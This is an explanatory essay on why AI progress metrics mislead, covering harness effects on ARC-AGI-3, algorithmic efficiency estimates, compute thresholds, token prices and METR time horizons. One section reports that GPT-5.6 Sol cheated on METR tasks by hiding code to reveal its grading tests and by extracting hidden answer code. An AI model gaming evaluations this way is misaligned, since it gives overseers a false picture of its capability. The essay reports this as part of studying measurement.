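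The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for declaring a new era based on the earlier model's 99.9%. The criticism is fair, but the headline overstates the harness's role. The adapter lets the model keep and reuse its own work, but doesn't contain solutions to the games. With similar features, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, so the harness alone can't explain a score near 100%.

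The harness distorts the trend in ARC Prize's table of results, which gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness or the cost. The table shows OpenAI's best score rising from 7.78% on 9 July to 99.95% on 2 September, a gain of 92 points in eight weeks. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which would make the gain about 55 points. The other 37 points came from the change of harness. Even a 55-point gain is remarkable, but a reader of the table couldn't tell how much of the rise came from the harness.

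### Plotting score against cost

A chart can avoid much of this confusion by showing each model's score against its cost per task. ARC Prize's leaderboard does this, and joins each model's results at different levels of reasoning effort into a line. Readers can then compare models at the same cost, or see how much each one costs to reach the same score. If a new model's line lies above the old one, the model is better at that cost, whereas a new point further along the old line only reflects more spending.

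Artificial Analysis publishes a similar chart for its Intelligence Index. It highlights the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both score and cost. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, the same as GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. The cost of that level of ability had fallen by about 85% in less than three months, but a chart of record scores would not show this because GPT-6.2 Sol set no record.

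Such a chart still needs a label for the harness, since GPT-6 Astra's best run with the adapter was cheaper and more successful than its best run without it. The plotted costs can also be wrong. When ARC Prize raised its cost estimate for o3 from $20 to $200 per puzzle, the model's point moved to the right, although its answers were the same.

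## Algorithmic efficiency: why training compute, cost and price mislead

A chart of training compute can mislead even if every figure on it is right. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same arithmetic, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP produces a better model today than it did two years ago. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given performance. Researchers often express its growth as a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed performance falls by half. If *t* is the number of months since a base date and *h* is the halving time, then

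efficiency gain = 2^(t/h)

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain

Suppose a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP and another, two years later, with 5 × 10^25. A compute chart shows a fivefold increase. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, it halves three times in those two years. Training is then eight times as efficient, and effective compute has grown 40-fold.

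### How researchers estimate the halving time

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked at how well each predicted the next token in standard collections of text. They started from a known formula for a model's prediction error:

error = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of adjustable connections in the model, D is the number of tokens in its training data, and the other letters are constants. The error shrinks as developers use larger models and more text. The researchers assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing N and D by a fixed percentage each year, and fitted the two growth rates to the data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so adding the two rates gives the growth rate of effective compute.

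The resulting halving time was 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.4). Pooling the ten best versions of the formula gave a similar halving time of 7.8 months, but with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

The trend, projected from 2014 to 2023, implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient. The researchers were wary of this number because they found no gain of even 10,000 times in their data.

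Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing gains by training small models with and without well-known improvements and measuring how much compute each one saved. Most saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

The researchers then compared the LSTM, the standard network design before 2017, with the Transformer, which replaced it, at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. They estimate that it was equivalent to having about 77 times as much compute at 2017 budgets, and that the advantage of an early version of the Transformer was equivalent to 352 times as much at 2023 budgets. A better balance between model size and training data added a factor of 3.7, and all the other changes they counted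 added a factor of 2.6. Multiplying the 2023 figure by these two factors gives a total gain of about 3,360 times. The Transformer and the better balance, whose benefits both depend on scale, account for 88% of that gain in logarithmic terms.

So much of what looks like steady invention may come from using a few old inventions in ever larger models. The measured rate of progress also depends on the architecture used as the baseline. In the researchers' example, developers add a feature that always halves the compute a Transformer needs, then train larger models every year without inventing anything else. Efficiency doubles once and then stops growing when measured against ordinary Transformers, but grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs.

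The experiments used models with at most 29 million connections, so the figures for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation. The figures also leave a 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000, which better training data might explain.

### Why the estimates range from 1.6 to 60 times a year

Newer estimates differ even more. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* implies a halving time of two months. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models and found a shared gain of 7.5 times between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5 times a year.

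Anson Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess that algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. It also lists an estimate of 6-fold a year from the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues that combined many benchmarks into one scale.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Methods alone, with data and model size fixed | 1.6× |
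| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction of text, 2012–2023 | 2.7× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Scores on a broad knowledge test | 3.5× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Ability estimated from many benchmarks | 6× |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | 10× |
| MIRI | Least compute yet used to reach each score | 60× |

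One reason the estimates vary is that only some include improvements in training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared improvements in model design between 2019 and 2025 with improvements in public training text, and found that the text improvements made more difference. The paper warns against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. Still, an estimate that holds data fixed probably leaves out a large part of the gain.

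The high estimates mostly measure how quickly other companies catch up with the leaders. MIRI tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each level of ability, and measured how quickly that minimum fell. Later companies can copy published methods, and may even train on the first model's answers, so they need less compute than the company that got there first. A rapid fall in the compute needed to catch up therefore doesn't show that the leaders are improving their own methods at the same rate.

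Such trends also rest on very few models, so comparing one pair can produce an absurd result. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly gain continued for a year, efficiency would rise 5^12-fold, or about 244 million times. The gap reflects a difference in efficiency between the two companies. Mertens and colleagues found large differences even within companies. After they adjusted for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their compute as those at the 10th. Ho acknowledges that the 2024 study ignored differences between companies, and notes that a critic thinks the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

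The disagreement greatly affects forecasts. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI that does AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips or more human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of all simulations, in 0% of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

### Compute thresholds in law

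Some laws use training compute to pick out models that need extra scrutiny. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the EU AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A US executive order used the same threshold, but *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the order is no longer in force.

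Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP has a dangerous ability. The table shows how much compute another developer would need to reproduce that ability later, at four rates of efficiency gain. The second row assumes the compute needed halves every eight months, and the others use Epoch AI's best guess and the two ends of its interval.

| Efficiency gain a year | After one year | After two years | After three years | Reaches 10^25 after |
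|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| 2.8× | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 27 months |
| 10× | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 | 12 months |
| 50× | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^20 | 7 months |

At the eight-month rate, the compute needed to train a model with the same ability falls well below the Californian threshold within two years and below both thresholds within three. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 is a similar real case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts its training compute at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds, and describes it as near the state of the art in August 2025.

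The table may exaggerate how soon small training runs become dangerous. If the largest savings appear only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, a developer with a hundredth of the compute may not get the same gain. But Mertens and colleagues found that small models had improved quickly. The least compute any major developer used to reach a modest score on their knowledge test fell 50-fold in about two years. Both findings can be true if most of the improvement in small models came from better data and from copying larger models, which the experiments on network design did not test.

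A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Bengio and colleagues report that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP and that compute for the most intensive models grows about fivefold a year. A run at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP uses a tenth of the compute of a 10^26 run. If that trend continued for two years, it would use only about 1/250 of the compute of the largest run, and the threshold would cover many models far behind the frontier.

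These two problems lead to opposite proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, whereas *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that thresholds must fall as training becomes more efficient. It makes sense to raise the threshold to watch the few most advanced models and to lower it to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, so a single threshold can't serve both aims for long.

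There is still a good case for using compute thresholds as an easy first filter. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that compute is quantifiable and objective, and that regulators can act on it early. A developer can estimate how much compute a model will need before training starts, when there is no model to test. Compute is also most informative at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to it. But a model below the threshold may still be dangerous, and regulators currently have no independent technical means of checking the figures developers report. The European Commission can revise its threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament, although the law contains no formula for doing so.

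### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, it reported a training cost of about $5.6 million. It had multiplied about 2.8 million chip-hours of training by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the model's official training, not earlier research and experiments. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, many investors took the figure as the cost of competing with a frontier lab. The chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

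A lab spends far more than the cost of one successful training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, around 900 times DeepSeek's figure. Most of OpenAI's compute that year went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Spending by labs has since grown. For July to September 2026 alone, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion.

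The factor of 900 comes from comparing one training run with a whole year of research. It is fairer to compare DeepSeek's run with another training run, such as the pre-training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for that, about 36 times DeepSeek's figure. Even this ratio doesn't measure DeepSeek's advantage in efficiency, because the two models had different abilities.

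The $5.6 million figure is still meaningful, because DeepSeek had made real technical improvements, including a more efficient way for the model to keep track of earlier text. Epoch AI sees these as part of a trend in which the cost of developing a model falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run that cost $5.6 million at the end of 2024 would have cost about $50 million two years earlier. That drop is impressive, but observers who knew the trend had reason to expect it.

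### GPT-5 and the supposed end of scaling

Each generation of GPT models had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern and probably used less than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the drop in compute seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including programming and search, although a chart of OpenAI's training compute would suggest that progress had reversed.

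Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for its compute. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training much more valuable. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

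OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI lacked the time, training material and spare compute for the necessary experiments, and was under pressure from competitors. The company's total spending on research compute was still rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the smaller final run was not evidence that it needed less compute overall.

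GPT-4.5 is weak evidence that larger models had stopped improving. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow estimated the normal benefit of extra compute from eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, too short a time for methods to change much. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, and its scores were on or above the trend from those models. Many people found it disappointing because cheaper methods had improved even faster.

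The savings from post-training could not continue at the same pace for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, spending on post-training would rise from $2 million to $200 million in eight months, matching the cost of the original pre-training. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. It also warned that training compute is becoming harder to define. If a large model generates the training data for a small one, an analyst has to decide whether to count the large model's compute in the small one's total.

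### Falling prices and rising bills

The price per token has dropped dramatically. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, documents a roughly 600-fold decline between 2020 and 2026. The naive reading is that AI has become 600 times cheaper to use. But the bill for a task depends on two numbers:

cost of a task = price per token × tokens used

Suppose the price falls from $10 to $2 per million tokens, while a new model that reasons at length uses 400,000 tokens on a task instead of 20,000. The price per token has fallen by 80%, but the task now costs 80 cents instead of 20. The user may get a much better answer for the extra money. A company's total bill can rise further if it gives AI more tasks.

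Another way to measure prices is to track the cost of a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks, using the cheapest model at each date that matched a given score. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. For example, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model scored 53% and cost 12 cents per million tokens, a 300-fold drop in price.

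The range is wide partly because some trends are based on as few as four models. The fastest declines began after January 2024, and Epoch AI cautions that they may not last. It also left out reasoning models, which use so many more tokens that comparing them by price per token would be misleading.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, counted the tokens each model used and calculated the full cost of running a benchmark. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, a much slower decline than Epoch AI's median. This range agrees with Epoch AI's later rough estimate and is the safer figure for judging what a user pays.

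Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because new records tend to require larger models or longer reasoning. A company's cost per task will fall if it keeps to a fixed standard of performance, but may rise if it always buys the best model.

### Why prices fall

A lower price doesn't necessarily mean better technology. Sellers may have found more efficient methods or bought better chips, but competition may also have cut their profit margins. *The Price of Progress* separates these causes by comparing price trends for all models with those for open-weight models. Any company can run an open-weight model, so competition should already keep its price close to the cost of running it. If prices fall faster across all models than for open-weight ones, the difference probably reflects shrinking margins. The paper then allows for chip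 performance getting 30% cheaper each year, and attributes the rest of the price decline to better methods.

The table gives the yearly factors for two benchmarks. Multiplying the first three rows gives the total, apart from rounding.

| Cause of the price decline | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Thinner margins | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Better chips | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Better methods | 3.2× | 3.3× |
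| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |

On these figures, prices for mathematics fell about twice as fast as prices for science, almost entirely because of competition. Reading the price trend as a measure of technical progress would have overstated that progress by a factor of 1.7 a year in science and 3.6 in mathematics. These estimates are rough, with a 90% confidence interval for the total of 2.4 to 11.5 on the science test and 5.3 to 25.9 on the mathematics test. Epoch AI looked for thinner margins in its own data but found no clear evidence of them.

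The gain from methods, a factor of about 3 per year, is close to the 2.7 that Ho and colleagues reported in 2024. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists both alongside a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. But the price study concerns the cost of running finished models, while Ho and colleagues measured the compute needed to train them. A developer can improve one without the other, so the similarity doesn't confirm either figure.

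"Better methods" also includes distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with only 3% of its training compute. Phi 4 belongs to a family of small models known for training on text written by other models. Distillation makes existing abilities much cheaper, but the small model's training cost usually excludes the expense of building the larger one. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so a 300-fold fall in the price of matching GPT-4's science score doesn't mean that everything GPT-4 could do became 300 times cheaper.

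## Task length: how the METR time horizon is built and misread

Training compute and prices have exact units, but they don't measure what a model can do. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed measuring ability in human working time, a unit that is easy to picture. It introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

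METR's chart shows exponential growth in record time horizons, the length of the mostly programming tasks that the best models complete half the time. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin observes that people often share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. News coverage also tends to treat it as a measure of general ability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), for example, summarised the doubling in task length as AI getting twice as good roughly every seven months.

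### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Every task is self-contained, and a computer can check the result. Each must be a single piece of work that several people couldn't easily divide among themselves, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a 1,000-hour task.

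To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. When METR has no successful human attempt at a task, a researcher estimates its length.

The model attempts each task about six to eight times, in a harness with limits on tokens and time. Each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

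chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 1/2, so *h* is the 50% horizon. *h* and β are set to the values that best match the model's passes and failures. Because the formula uses the ratio of *t* to *h*, it treats the step from one hour to two like the step from ten hours to twenty.

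METR plots the time horizon of each record-setting model against its release date, with the horizon on a logarithmic axis. The slope of a straight line fitted to the points gives the doubling time.

For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in late 2025, has horizons of 161 minutes at 50% success and 31 minutes at 80%. (METR's January 2026 table lists the 50% horizon as 173 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 81 to 411.) An 80% chance of success at 31 minutes requires (31/161)^β = 1/4, so β is about 0.84. For an eight-hour (480-minute) task, (480/161)^0.84 is about 2.5, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + 2.5), or about 29%.

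| Time the task takes a human | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% |
| 31 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 70% |
| 2 hours 41 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 29% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

A time horizon therefore doesn't separate the tasks a model can complete from those it can't. This model has a fair chance of completing a full-day task, but fails three in ten one-hour tasks.

The percentages are averages over different tasks, and the success rate on a single task can be far from the average. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with that last group.

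### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, but it is often mistaken for the time a model can work on its own. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete, so a model with an eight-hour horizon may need only an hour or two for a task that takes a person eight hours.

METR's human testers came to each task with little background, as the models did, so an eight-hour task is not the same as a day in an experienced employee's job. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time.

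The horizon also varies widely between kinds of work. METR's Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive screens poorly. A two-hour horizon in software would correspond to one to three minutes of using a computer by sight.

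For some kinds of work, how long a task takes a person barely predicts whether a model will succeed at it, so a time horizon means little. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR found only a low correlation between the two on tasks about understanding video. It also cites an April 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time to be a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Kwa adds that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs with prices attached, and says he still doesn't know why.

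A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to what people can safely delegate. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, because errors are damaging or hard to spot. Extending the curve for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a 98% horizon of about a minute and a half. That figure shows how steeply the horizon falls as the required success rate rises, but it isn't a usable estimate. Kwa calculates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

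Doubling the horizon doesn't double the work that AI can take over. A model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to fix. To measure how much time a model saves, researchers would need records of how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and correcting them.

### Equal multiples are not equal gains

The horizon is measured in human time, but equal increases in it don't necessarily represent equal increases in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They instead fitted a flexible curve relating length to difficulty, using a statistical model in which each task has its own difficulty.

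Task difficulty rose fairly steadily with length across most of the range, but was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that could do the 3-minute tasks was close to doing the 30-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. As models crossed the flat region, their horizons would have grown quickly with little gain in ability.

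Their versions predicted held-out results better than METR's method on all twelve measures they used. The largest changes were for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest models.

The study also partly supports METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). The chart may therefore track ability on METR's tasks quite well even where its labels in hours and minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between length and difficulty could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than a day.

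### How wide the error bars are

METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The January 2026 version had more long tasks, and its estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a narrower interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. With intervals this wide, a 10% or 20% lead is weak evidence that one model has a longer horizon than another.

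Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that it often amounts to a factor of two in either direction. The method of analysis also affects the result, especially for models that can do most of the tasks. The table shows how three alternative analyses change the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the record holder in March 2026.

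| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes count as successes | 9 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correction for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |

The first change seems absurd because it improves the model's results but shortens its 50% horizon. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the best fit is a flatter curve, which falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls and the 80% horizon almost doubles, to over two hours.

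The correction for human times accounts for errors in measuring and estimating how long tasks take. METR found that 80% of individual attempts by its testers fell within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fell within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose lengths METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR considers its correction very uncertain and can't rule out that the right one is zero.

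By May 2026, METR's website warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### The three horizons of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced an even wider range of estimates. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would later grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

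METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure. It also calculated what the time horizon would be if it discarded these attempts or counted them as successes.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

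The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, even though the model and its answers were the same. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, but METR's longest task takes less than 30 hours. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so there was little evidence of where the curve should fall.

A time horizon exaggerates such differences because a modest change in the success rate can change the horizon greatly. On a curve as steep as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, raising the success rate at a given task length from 50% to 75% multiplies the horizon by 3.7.

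A reader who saw only the 11.3-hour figure could have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly weaker than Opus 4.6, a model from several months earlier, while one who saw only the 270-hour figure could have thought AI could now do nearly seven weeks of human work.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report because METR had seen confidential information, but METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result.

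### The November 2026 update

METR needed harder tasks, and in November 2026 it published results on a new set. Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours, a little over three working days, for public models on tasks with checkable answers. They also report a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold when it doubles every seven months.

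The update also included work that is harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

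Models were improving at this work too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier it had rated models "clearly below the bar". These labels don't show how fast models are improving, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore applies only to work that a computer can check. Judgement could be improving as quickly, more slowly or in occasional jumps.

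### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Critics of the METR chart focus on its long tasks, because those now determine the horizons of the best models. The January 2026 version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The rest had estimated lengths. One commenter on *How to game the METR plot* judged from the interval for Opus 4.5 that there wasn't enough data for reliable conclusions.

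Kwa replies that the long-run trend can tolerate large errors because the tasks span roughly a 10,000-fold range of lengths. Suppose METR's latest horizons are twice as long as they should be. Over six years, a seven-month doubling time means about ten doublings, and removing one lengthens the doubling time to just under eight months. But one year with a four-month doubling time contains only three doublings, and removing one lengthens the doubling time to six months. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that errors in the long tasks could distort the apparent speed-up of 2025.

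The choice of human testers could bias horizons in either direction. The testers averaged about five years of experience, and Kwa accepts that top engineers would be faster, which would shorten the measured task lengths and the horizons. An engineer's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* gives the example of a task that involves speeding up code with graphics chips, where someone familiar with the code might finish sooner and someone who had never programmed such chips would take longer.

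METR's treatment of failed attempts has the opposite effect. If a person gives up after six hours, the task probably takes that person more than six hours, but METR leaves the attempt out of its average. METR says it excludes these attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. Including them would increase the estimated task lengths, and therefore the horizons.

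*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) tested how much these problems matter by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

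The doubling time is stable because a constant error doesn't change the slope, as with contaminated scores. But the error could vary with task length. For example, ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, though the available data can't test this. Those tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones, and the chart would understate the growth in horizons.

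### Tidy tasks and training for the test

Other objections concern what the tasks leave out. The engineer's review argues that what matters most about a long task is whether its result can be checked automatically. The reviewer expects that within five years models will complete half of all month-long tasks that have such a check. In real software work, though, correctness is often ambiguous and mistakes can have consequences.

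METR largely agrees. It found in its original paper that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and in a later study that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks its own employees assign than on METR's original tasks. In its defence, METR says it found similar exponential trends in other fields. Witkin replies in Transformer that the tests in those fields share the same weaknesses, including guessed human completion times and unrealistic tasks, so the similar trends add little support.

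Witkin also argues that AI companies train their models aggressively for all these tests. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, which limits direct leaks. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%. But Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the tasks responsible for the fall.

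Keeping test tasks secret does not prevent companies from training on similar ones. Kwa concedes that companies can train on anything a computer can grade, so a gradable test will probably overstate real-world performance unless it is more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is difficult to achieve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, likewise treats a horizon as a summary of one benchmark that depends on how long its tasks take humans and what kind of tasks they are.

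The chart can also lead observers to underestimate AI. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra notes that METR's set contained 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run), which would take a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but someone who took a 12-hour horizon as a limit would not have expected them. Both projects had very clear specifications, which probably helped.

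### What the slope can support

The slope of METR's chart is more reliable than the horizon of any one model, but it depends on the year the line starts. METR's January 2026 data give a doubling time of 196 days if the line starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. That is growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year, so a newspaper could report any of these rates accurately and leave its readers with very different impressions.

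The choice of tasks also affects the slope. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's earlier task set and is 131 days on the new one. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The finding of exponential growth has held up better. METR's critics have tried other curves for the relationship between task length and success, and many of those curves still produce an exponential trend, according to a reply to *How to game the METR plot*.

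Models that fit METR's existing data about equally well can make very different predictions. Jonas Moss showed this with four reasonable models in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Kwa gives an example from a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a group that predicts AI development. Changing one assumption about how quickly the doublings speed up can move the arrival of an AI that automates programming from 2028 to 2050.

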